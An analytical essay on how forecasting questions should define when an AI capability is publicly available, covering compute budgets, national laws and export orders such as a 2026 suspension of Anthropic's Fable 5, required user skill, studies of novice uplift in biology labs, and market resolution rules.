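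The budget is $100,000 in 2025 dollars, including hardware and electricity. Ten RTX 5090s at $9,400 each would leave $6,000. If each card drew 600 watts and electricity cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of training would use about $7,900 of electricity and put the total over budget. At the 2025 price of $2,500 each, the budget would have covered 40 cards before electricity.

Hardware counts at its market value when the training happens. Someone who bought ten cards for $25,000 in 2025 would have to count them at $94,000 in October 2026, before the adjustment for inflation. The full value counts even if the training takes only a week, so a short run on $1 million of equipment fails. This rule favours small, slow projects, which are also the hardest for a regulator to detect.

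The hardware must be commercially available to individuals. This includes much more than normal home computers. Several devices can work together, and even a quantum computer qualifies if individuals can buy one within the budget. The criteria don't require that anyone can run the finished AGI at home.

Cloud computing doesn't count, however cheap it is. A $5,000 training run on rented machines would be a remarkable sign that AGI was within reach of small groups, but it wouldn't resolve the question. Excluding cloud computing fits the question's purpose, since a cloud company can check what its customers do or cut them off.

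The budget excludes staff costs and earlier experiments. A laboratory could therefore spend $1 billion on researchers and failed runs, then train the final system for $90,000 and resolve the question Yes. The question would have measured the right thing if the laboratory published its method, because others could then repeat the last step cheaply. But if it kept the method secret, small groups would be no closer to an AGI of their own. The system doesn't have to be released either, so the question only measures whether such a system exists within the cost limit.

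**Fine-tuning**, or further training of an existing model, is probably the easiest route to a Yes. The developer can start from an open base model without counting its training cost, provided that someone else made it and it is "uncontroversially" not already an AGI. The second condition gets harder to apply as base models improve, because people may disagree about whether the fine-tuning made the difference. Haiku told a trader that fine-tuning through a company's API doesn't qualify, because the company controls it.

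The question is annulled if AI disempowers or kills humanity before anyone meets the criteria, or if somebody first uses an advanced AI to stop small groups from building AGI at all. In either case, the question would lose its point. A forecast is therefore conditional on neither happening first, and someone who thinks these outcomes are likely could give a different answer if there were no annulment rule.

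The criteria are unusually careful, but the two versions, which resolve the same way, had very different forecasts: 5% on Metaculus in November 2025 and 56% on a copy of the Manifold page. Only 13 people had forecast on Metaculus, and the Manifold market was similarly small, so neither forecast is very reliable.

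## Legal availability across countries

A question about public availability has to specify where the capability must be legal and what "legal" means. A downloaded model can be carried into a country with different laws. Access to online services varies even more, since a company can block whole countries or be ordered to by a government. The company may need permission to offer the system, the user may need permission to use it, and the task itself may be forbidden. People also call a service unavailable in a country when it would be legal there but the company doesn't offer it.

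### Permission and choice

In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models in the state unless it met conditions that included outside approval of its safeguards and a ban on minors, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026). Under his request, existing models could stay available. Scribner (2026) points out in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that states can use existing powers to limit who uses AI, what it does and where people use it. Whether a model is "legal in the United States" may therefore depend on the state.

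Governments can also limit a release without banning it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. If OpenAI was free to refuse, a public release would have been legal throughout the preview. A question based only on legality would then have resolved Yes while almost nobody could use the model.

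Some rules apply to users instead. In February 2025, the Australian government ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, from their devices. Civil servants and all other Australians could still use it at home, so it was still publicly available in Australia.

Other rules ban a task without banning the models that can do it. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited employers from using AI to infer their staff's emotions from faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A forecasting question on whether firms can use AI to monitor their employees' moods would therefore resolve No in the EU, even though those firms can legally buy a general model that can do this and use it for other work.

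In Iran, a company's choice can matter more than the law. A US sanctions licence called D-2 allows companies to provide many internet communication services to Iranians but doesn't require them to. Mehr News' *ادامه اختلال در چت جیپیتی؛ آمریکا چند هوش دیگر را فیلتر کرد؟* (2026) reports that in October 2026, some Iranians who opened ChatGPT without a VPN (which makes a user appear to be in another country) saw a message that it wasn't available in their region. Mehr, an Iranian news agency, suspects US sanctions policy, but the head of Iran's internet infrastructure company said the cause was still unknown.

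A downloadable model's licence can exclude a region. Meta's terms for Llama 4 (2025) give people and companies based in the EU no right to use its multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, although they may use products that others build with them. EU guidelines give developers a reason to exclude the region. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that if another company builds a model into its own product, the original developer keeps its legal duties for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. Companies also release some products later in certain regions. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but didn't open it to the EU until the end of February 2025.

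Most questions about economic use need to require both that a capability be legal in a country and that a company serve that country. A model that nobody offers in France could satisfy a question that requires only that the capability be "legal in France". Requiring only that a company serve France isn't enough either, because the task might be illegal there.

### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to approved partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter from US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Greenberg Traurig's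 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons.

The order applied to both foreign persons and places outside the United States. The export rules define a "foreign person" as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A French citizen lawfully living in Chicago could therefore keep using Fable, but an American in Paris arguably could not.

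Nobody tested this distinction, because Anthropic turned off both models for everyone that night. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

The government gave its reasons gradually. Lutnick's letter didn't explain the restrictions, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The administration later said that Amazon had raised concerns about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not from a phone call. He also said that it hadn't required a review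 by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Only anonymous sources have suggested that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that such a narrow finding didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

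Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large financial interest in the claim it was testing. Still, Kessler doesn't appear to have given the committee any finding that contradicted its results.

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but Fable's restrictions stayed in place. For the next four days, a foreign engineer at a listed company could lawfully use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while US citizens couldn't use Fable at all.

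The restrictions on Fable ended on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to search for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

| Period in 2026 | Legal to offer Fable 5 to citizens in the US? | Legal to offer it to foreign persons? | Could the public use it? |
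|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June until the order on 12 June | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From the order until 30 June | Yes | Only with a licence | No |
| After the lifting on 30 June | Yes | Yes | No |
| From 1 July | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A question about legality for Americans would have resolved Yes throughout, including the weeks when no American could use the model.

Even the table's "only with a licence" entry is debatable, because lawyers disagreed about whether the order was valid. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release, partly because regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government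 could reply that foreign laboratories can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

If a court had later ruled against the government, someone could have claimed that foreign access was lawful all along. A resolver shouldn't have to settle that dispute, so the question can treat any official order as valid while it is in force, even if a court later overturns it.

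### A return for Americans only

Polymarket opened its market on Fable's return when it was unclear whether foreigners would regain access. It would count a return that restored public access within the United States, even if Anthropic excluded customers "based on nationality". This was a sensible choice for a question about US customers. Most people in the country would have been eligible, since the order didn't cover citizens or lawful residents.

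A companion market covered when the government would end its ban on foreign use. Around 19 June, according to Polymarket Explorer (2026), traders gave a 71% chance that US customers would have Fable back by 1 July, but only a 32% chance that the government would end the ban by 30 June. The one-day difference in deadlines can't plausibly explain a gap of 39 percentage points. Traders seem to have taken an Americans-only return seriously, although Polymarket's strict rules on which official statements counted as ending the ban may also have lowered the second probability. A single market on "Fable's return" would not have shown this difference.

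But to bring the model back for Americans only, Anthropic would have had to find out which users were American. Asking users to tick a box would have been easy but a weak defence against criminal penalties. Anthropic had recently added a clause to its privacy policy that let it ask for a driver's licence or passport in some circumstances. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, this was unlikely to bring the model back. Many foreigners living in the United States have American driver's licences, so a licence doesn't prove citizenship.

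A US passport proves citizenship, but many Americans don't have one. If Anthropic had accepted only US passports, and half of adult citizens had one, the other half would have been locked out of Fable, at least until they got one, even though the order allowed them to use it. Polymarket's text permitted exclusion by nationality but didn't address exclusion for missing paperwork. One trader could have argued that Fable was public because it was open to all Americans, and another that it wasn't because half of them couldn't use it. A requirement that 90% of adults be able to pass the check would resolve this case as No.

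Users' nationality would have been even harder to check on the API. Greenberg Traurig notes that foreign nationals can reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or through autonomous agents that send it requests. Anthropic could have checked the company that held the account, but not everyone who used that company's software. It might therefore have reopened the app for verified Americans and left the API closed. It is unclear from Polymarket's text whether that would have counted as making the model publicly available.

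Anthropic restored everyone's access at once, so these distinctions did not matter in the end, but the dates did. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026) shows that contract trading at 41 cents while it was still open. Under its terms, the contract should have resolved No, because the government lifted the ban on 30 June but customers did not regain access until 1 July. The companion contract on whether the ban would end by 30 June should have resolved Yes.

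### Definitions from US and EU law

A question writer could borrow a definition from legislation instead of writing a new one. Two that look suitable at first are "published" in the US Export Administration Regulations and "making available on the market" in the EU's AI Act.

The US definition exists to limit export controls, since there is little point in requiring a licence for information that anyone can already get. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from the controls once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Ways to do this include subscriptions open to any buyer, public libraries, open conferences and public websites.

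This definition fits an open-weight model that anyone can download and share. It fits a hosted model poorly because the public gets the model's answers but not its software. If access to answers isn't enough, a chatbot could have a billion users and still not count as "published". Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the exception for Fable, but its own description of what users receive makes that doubtful.

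It can also be too generous. Submitting an algorithm to a journal counts as publication if the author intends it to become public on acceptance, so a method can count as published months before the public sees it. Some things remain controlled even when they are public, such as files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun frame. A resolver who checked only whether the export rules applied would conclude that the public didn't have such a file.

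The EU definition instead establishes when a company's legal duties apply. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "making available" as the commercial supply of a system or model "for distribution or use on the Union market", whether paid or free. The first such supply is "placing on the market".

This definition does not require public access. Supplying a model to one approved bank in Frankfurt would count. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company's internal use of its model can also count, if that use is essential to a product or service it provides to others. But a hobbyist who gives away a model outside any commercial activity may not meet the definition, even if a million people download it.

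| Invented case | "Published" (US) | "Made available on the market" (EU) | Can the public use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the EU can subscribe to a chatbot | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| A company supplies a model to one approved bank in Frankfurt | No | Yes | No |
| A hobbyist posts weights that anyone may copy | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| A researcher submits an unreleased algorithm to a journal | Yes | No | No |

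"Placing on the market" causes another problem because it happens only once. If Anthropic first supplied Fable in the EU on 9 June, it placed the model on the market that day, and turning the model off three days later didn't undo that.

The AI Act contains a better phrase, although it was written for physical places such as streets and shops. The Act defines a "publicly accessible space" as one open to "an undetermined number of natural persons", even if entry has conditions or capacity is limited. This wording fits a paid service with usage limits quite well, and it excludes access restricted to a list of chosen partners. A definition for forecasting questions would also need to limit which conditions are allowed, because otherwise vetted access might qualify.

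A question that borrows a legal definition should quote its text, because laws change. On 19 November 2026, for example, the United States formally abolished an export category for the weights of advanced models, which the government had already said it wouldn't enforce (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The same rule began requiring licences for advanced chips that data centres use to provide large amounts of remote computing to Chinese companies. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also covers remote computing used to train or supply models for those companies. A model could therefore become harder to offer in China even if no government order names it.

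### How many countries?

Legal availability in any one country is the easiest condition to meet. It gives the earliest date, but a company could satisfy it with a trial in a country as small as Monaco. This may be acceptable for questions about misuse, since someone who wants to do harm can travel there or fake their location, but it is of little use for economic questions.

Naming a country is usually better because the resolver has to check only one set of laws and one entry on the company's list of supported countries. But events in that country may be unusual. For example, a question about the EU might measure the effect of the AI Act more than the spread of the capability.

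A question author who wants to cover the whole world can require availability in countries that together hold a set share of the world's population. The United Nations projects that population to be about 8.3 billion in 2026.

| Where people can lawfully use the capability | Population | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | 0.35 billion | 4% |
| EU only | 0.45 billion | 5% |
| India only | 1.48 billion | 18% |
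| Everywhere except China and India | 5.41 billion | 65% |
| Everywhere except China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | 6.62 billion | 79.8% |
| Everywhere except China, Russia and Iran | 6.65 billion | 80.1% |
| Everywhere except China | 6.89 billion | 83% |
| Everywhere except the EU | 7.85 billion | 95% |

A threshold of 80% would be a bad choice. A service that left out China, Russia and Iran would just pass, but also leaving out North Korea would make it just fail, although hardly anyone there could have used it. A service can't reach 90% without China, which the leading American services don't officially cover. At 50%, a service can leave out both China and India and still pass comfortably. A late launch in the EU wouldn't change the result at any of these thresholds if the service is available everywhere else.

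If the question is about a capability, the resolver should combine the countries that different companies serve. Suppose an American model passes the test everywhere except China, Russia and Iran, and a Chinese model sold only in China passes it too. Together they cover 97% of the world's population. Counting them separately would give 80% and 17%, and a question with a 90% threshold would wrongly resolve No.

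A model may also be available in only part of a country. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic kept Ukraine on its list of supported countries but removed Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions. OBOZ.UA's *Anthropic заблокувала Claude на окупованих і прифронтових територіях України* found that Claude no longer worked in the city of Zaporizhzhia, which Ukraine controls. A resolver who only checked whether "Ukraine" was on the list would have missed these regional exclusions.

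One solution is to count a country if at least 90% of its adults can lawfully use the capability where they live. If a court kept OpenAI's new models out of Florida, which has about 7% of the US population, the United States would still count. If California also blocked them, the United States would no longer count, because the two states together have nearly a fifth of the population.

These rules would have given different results for an Americans-only return of Fable in June. It would have met a one-country rule, and a US rule if the identity check was easy enough to pass, but failed any population rule with a threshold above 4%. The first two results are the useful ones for forecasters interested in American firms, but they would badly mislead anyone who cared about global access.

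### Obtainable without being lawful

People often use products that no one is allowed to supply to them. When OBOZ.UA tested Claude from Zaporizhzhia, it could open the chatbot with a VPN. In Iran, too, mainly people without a VPN had trouble with ChatGPT.

A VPN user may not get everything that an ordinary customer gets. OBOZ.UA reported that one user in Kherson couldn't activate Claude's paid Pro plan. Payment cards and phone numbers can reveal a person's country even when their internet address doesn't, and the company may close the account later. A VPN also can't change someone's nationality, so it would not have made foreign access lawful under the June order, though it might have made that access harder to detect.

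For questions about economic use, access through a VPN shouldn't count, because a firm is unlikely to build its business on a service that could cut it off for breaking the terms. For questions about misuse, VPN access should count if the capability works reliably through it.

Leaked weights make the gap between lawful access and possible access much wider. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Meta had not decided to release them publicly, but within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Although a company can block a VPN user, it can't retrieve a file from thousands of computers. The US export rules don't specify who must make something public for it to count as "published", so it's unclear whether leaked weights qualify.

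Developers in Spain and Brazil can both download Llama 4's weights from a public website, but Meta's licence permits only the developer in Brazil to use them. A question about whether Europeans "can download" the model should therefore resolve Yes, but a question about whether they can lawfully use it should resolve No.

Counting unlawful access makes a question harder to settle. A resolver can't be expected to download stolen weights and test them, so the author has to accept other evidence, such as confirmation from two independent security researchers that the files are genuine and work. A rumour on a forum shouldn't be enough, because people post fake files.

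An author who needs to know about both economic use and misuse should ask two questions. For the lawful version, the clause could read:

> The capability is lawfully available in countries that together have at least 50% of the world's population. A country counts if at least 90% of its adults live where a provider openly offers them the capability, and no law or official order in force on the day of the test forbids the offer, their access or the stated task. Different providers may cover different countries. Population figures are the UN's projections for the year the question opened. Access through VPNs, leaked weights or copies that breach a licence does not count.

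If Anthropic's supported countries include most of the world outside China, Fable 5 would have met this clause for ordinary coding from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. It would not have met the clause if access had returned only for Americans. For a question about misuse, the question writer can drop the requirements about laws and licences and ask whether a person in any country can obtain the capability by any means short of breaking into the developer's systems.

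## How much technical skill the user may need

A capability can be cheap, legal and open to anyone but still work only for people who can program. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when the user turned on two API settings, but few people outside software development have changed an API setting. A question about public availability therefore has to specify its reference user's technical skill.

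### From a plain request to further training

The table lists five levels of skill. The middle column is a rough judgment, and the hours and amounts in the last column are only examples.

| What the user has to do | Who can do it | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Type a plain request | Most adults who use a phone or computer | "The user describes the task in ordinary words in the default app" |
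| Choose settings | Regular users of AI, and others if someone tells them what to change | "The user may change any setting that the product's help pages explain" |
| Install a local model | Hobbyists, and anyone patient enough to follow a guide | "The user may install free software from public instructions but writes no code" |
| Write a scaffold | Programmers | "The user has a year's programming experience and may spend 40 hours on software around the model" |
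| Train the model further | Machine-learning engineers and dedicated amateurs | "The user has trained a model before and may spend 200 hours and $5,000 on computing" |

Access methods don't follow a strict order of difficulty. A good installer can make a local model almost as easy to use as a website, provided the computer has enough memory. If a programmer publishes a working scaffold, other people only have to install it. Question writers should therefore base the skill requirement on the easiest method that works on the day of the test.

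Someone who has never programmed can ask a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on request, to install a model or write a simple scaffold. A question that requires a capability to work for "a user with no programming experience" would have excluded nearly every scaffold in 2023. By late 2026, the same wording includes some scaffolds, because an agent can do the programming for the user.

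This is the right result for most questions, because people can do more with an agent's help. The reference user should be allowed any AI tool on public sale on the day of the test, as long as its cost counts towards the price ceiling. An author who wants to track only the original capability could limit the user to tools that existed when the question opened, but the resolver might then need an old version of an agent that its developer has withdrawn.

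### What a scaffold can add

The user's skill would hardly matter if experts got the same results as everyone else. Metaculus has evidence on this from its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, in which 39 developers described how they had built their forecasting bots for its autumn 2025 tournament. The main finding was that scaffolding choices make a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model.

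The estimate that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress comes from the same tournament. The five best bots led plain ones by 5 to 11 points, which equals about 5.6 to 12 months of progress at 0.9 points a month. Nine months is roughly the middle of that range.

The top five in any tournament are partly lucky, so a typical skilled developer would probably gain less. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that the confidence intervals for the ten best bots were about 8.5 points wide on average, which is similar to the whole effect. But the comparison could also understate the gap for ordinary users, because Metaculus gives its plain bots current news and combines five forecasts from each, which is more than most people would do when asking a chatbot a question.

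A job title would be a poor way to define the skill a user may need. Metaculus counted 173 bots in the spring tournament, and hobbyists made seven of the top ten. Some of the autumn tournament's top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build, while others took more than four months of full-time work. Among survey respondents, hours of work had almost no correlation with score.

One person can also beat the leading laboratories' own products for a while. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a scaffold that scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to find the rule that turns the first coloured grid into the second in a few example pairs, then apply it to a new grid. When ARC Prize announced the result in February 2026, the best score for a single model was 54.2%, by GPT-5.2 Pro.

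Land's system used existing models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It attempted each puzzle up to 29 times, giving the models the grids as text or as an image, or asking them to write a program to produce the answer. Three more runs of GPT-5.2 then compared all the attempts and chose two answers, since the test allows two guesses. This worked better than taking the most common answers, because the models often made the same mistake on the hardest puzzles. In Land's own run on the public puzzles, it solved seven more of the 167 test grids.

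Land, an independent researcher, developed the system over several months with help from AI coding tools, then published the code. After that, anyone who wanted a score of 72.9% could get Land's code running and pay for the models instead of designing a similar scaffold. This takes much less skill, but it isn't trivial. In the public run, only 2,216 of 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 succeeded, because of usage limits, timeouts and server errors.

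The scaffold also cost $38.99 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest effort setting, scored 52.9% for $1.90. The scaffold scored about 20 percentage points higher at about 20 times the cost. A $20 limit per task would have excluded it regardless of the user's skill.

Land expects the lead over single models to shrink and notes that newer models had already narrowed it at a fraction of the cost. Metaculus's figure similarly implies that plain models would catch up with today's best forecasting scaffolds in about nine months. If so, lowering the skill level in a question mostly delays the expected date by some months.

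### Four months of an engineer's time

Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* made engineering time part of its criteria. It asked whether an AI system, with any amount of scaffolding, would outperform the Metaculus community's combined forecast before 2026. If nobody showed this in time, and no negative result came out in the last quarter of 2025, the market would resolve to the author's personal probability that it could be done with "4 months of individual-engineering time", which could include fine-tuning.

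One trader, who had bet on No, thought it could be done in principle but wasn't sure anyone would do it in practice. A capability that is within reach isn't necessarily available, because nobody can use a forecasting system that an engineer could build but hasn't. If the engineer costs $15,000 a month and the work takes four months, the first forecast costs $60,000. A firm that needs a million forecasts would pay a negligible 6 cents each for the engineering, but a person with one question would never have the system built.

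The allowance is also vague. "Individual" could mean a hobbyist or one of the few people who train leading models for a living. Four months of work may achieve more each year as coding agents improve. The question limited the forecasting model to AI from before 2026, but it doesn't clearly prevent the engineer from using newer tools to build the scaffold.

The fallback also made the price hard to interpret. A late copy of the Manifold market shows a price of 51%, which could mean that traders saw an even chance of a clear result or that they were confident the author would end up about half convinced. These two readings would lead to different conclusions about what AI can do.

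Later evidence doesn't settle how much engineering skill the user would have needed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had probably matched people with exceptional forecasting records. But some of those systems came from xAI and Google DeepMind, and a large company's success in 2026 is weak evidence of what one engineer could have done with a 2025 model.

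A resolver could also look at the wrong systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a Metaculus chart of AI progress covers only models without forecasting scaffolds. The chart would be a poor source for a question that allows any amount of scaffolding.

A question can reasonably ask what someone could build with a set amount of engineering time. A regulator may worry about a small group willing to spend four months on an attack, and four months is an ordinary project length for a software company. But the question should require that an engineer has actually built the system within the allowed time, with a public record of the hours, the engineer's experience and the result. For the capability to count as available, the engineer would also have to release the finished system in a form that the reference user can run.

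### When access doesn't help a novice

A user may lack skills other than programming, such as laboratory skills. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, OpenAI's o3 had by early 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether a beginner using o3 could do anything new in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers assigned the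 groups.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks. Few people in the AI group succeeded even though almost every other condition for availability was met. They had free access to the best models of the time, without the usual safety classifiers.

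The researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that someone with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as someone without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after the trial, because so few people had completed the core tasks, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

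The trial had so few successes that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so even a success wouldn't show that a novice could do the work alone. The models date from mid-2025 and are now old.

In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish the core sequence. These predictions were about five times the actual rate for people with AI and about twice the actual rate for people without it. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Because even specialists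 can misjudge novices by this much, a forecasting question should specify how skilled the user is.

A newer analysis suggests that missing hands-on skill was only part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice, even on a step that needed only a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for one task, only 29 had a workable plan by their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of those with a workable plan and 20% of all 60.

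Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A randomised laboratory trial with these models might therefore find a larger benefit, but nobody seems to have published one yet.

On computer-based tasks, AI helped novices far more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). However, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a model's benchmark score would have overstated what these users could get from it.

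The word "novice" also needs a definition. Zhang and colleagues used it for people new to biology, but gave the programming tasks to participants who already knew Python. Someone new to both biology and programming might have done much worse.

### Installation without the supplier's help

The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on export controls for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses, provides a legal precedent for including the user's skill in a definition of availability. The participating governments maintain a common list of controlled goods, according to BIS (2013), the US export-control bureau. A General Software Note relaxes the controls on software that is already generally available.

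The US text, published by BIS, sets two conditions for exporting software to most countries under a licence exception. Retailers must sell the software from stock without restriction, whether over the counter, by mail, by telephone or electronically. It must also be "designed for installation by the user without further substantial support by the supplier".

The second condition would exclude an AI system that anyone can buy but that works only after the supplier's engineers have spent a month setting it up. It is sensible to exclude such a system, and the other legal definitions of "published" and "available" would not do so. The condition restricts only support from the supplier, so a user could still get help from a friend, an online guide or another company's coding agent.

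But the note doesn't specify who "the user" is. Land's code might be easy for a programmer to install and impossible for most other people. Someone who can install a program may still fail to get results from it, and the trial participants had nothing to install. A forecasting question can borrow the rule about supplier support, but it should test whether people complete the task.

### A panel of reference users

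The most direct test is to recruit people who match the description and watch what happens. Suppose an independent tester recruits five, and the capability counts as available if at least three succeed. If each has the same chance *p* of success and they work separately, the panel passes with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The table compares this rule with a larger panel and with rules under which one success is enough.

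| True success rate | At least 3 of 5 succeed | At least 8 of 15 succeed | At least 1 of 5 succeeds | At least 1 of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The five-person panel separates a capability that works for most reference users from one that works for few. If the true success rate is close to 50%, the result is mostly chance, and a larger panel doesn't help. Fifteen people give a much more reliable answer when the rate is 20% or 80%, but at 20 hours each and $25 an hour, they would cost $7,500 instead of $2,500.

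If a rule accepts one success by anyone, whether it is met depends mostly on how many people try. If 1,000 people attempt a task at which 1% succeed, at least one almost certainly will. The laboratory trial would have met this rule because four people with AI completed the core sequence, but five people without AI also completed it. At the AI group's success rate, a five-person panel would pass only about once in 770 tries.

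Because a single attacker can do great harm, a question about misuse might require only one success. It is still better to describe that attacker, perhaps as someone with a relevant degree and six months to work on the task, and to recruit test participants who match. Otherwise, a world expert's success could resolve the question Yes.

A panel shows what people can do with the AI, which isn't always the same as what the AI adds. In the trial, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without it. At those rates, a five-person panel would pass 82% of the time with AI and 60% of the time without it. A question author who wants to attribute success to the AI needs a second group without it, and that group has to be much larger than five. With panels of five at these rates, the AI panel would pass and the other fail only about a third of the time.

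The rules must also cover dropouts. Hong and colleagues counted them as failures in their main analysis. When they included only people who had attended nearly every session, the AI group's success rate at growing cells rose from 68.8% to 79.7%. Dropouts should normally count as failures, because people often give up when a task is too difficult. The tester can replace a recruit who leaves before starting.

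A clause for a capability that ordinary people should be able to use might read:

The reference user is an adult who uses a computer daily and has used a chatbot, but has never written a program or worked in the task's field. An independent tester recruits five such people, who each work alone for up to 20 hours. They may use public information and any AI tool sold to the public, but the developer gives no help beyond its published instructions. At least three of the five must complete the task. Anyone who starts and gives up counts as a failure.

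Under this clause, Land's score would almost certainly not have qualified before the code was public. With the code and a coding agent, three of five recruits might get it running in 20 hours, though the price ceiling could still exclude it. For a question about economic use, the question writer should replace the beginner with someone who does the task for a living, because a firm would normally give the work to a person who can recognise a bad answer.

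## Evidence, timing and changes to the rules

Five recruits might finish a test a week after the question's deadline, or the company might withdraw the model before they start. In either case, the resolver has to decide which evidence counts and which day it applies to. On some sites, the rules can also change while people are still betting.

### From a proposal to a final answer

Polymarket settles these markets through UMA's "optimistic oracle", so called because it accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects.

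1. Someone proposes Yes or No and posts a bond.
2. Anyone who disagrees has a fixed period in which to post a bond of their own. If nobody does, the proposal becomes final.
3. After one challenge, the question goes back for a new proposal.
4. If someone challenges that proposal too, holders of UMA tokens vote, and people with more tokens have more votes. The losing side forfeits its bond.

The bond discourages frivolous challenges only when little money is at stake. If the bond is $750 and a trader would collect $35,000 if the answer changed, a challenge is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 2%.

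UMA also rewards voters who side with the majority and penalises those who don't. This gives voters a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose, even if they read the criteria differently. If Polymarket posts a note on how to interpret the question, voters would naturally expect others to follow it.

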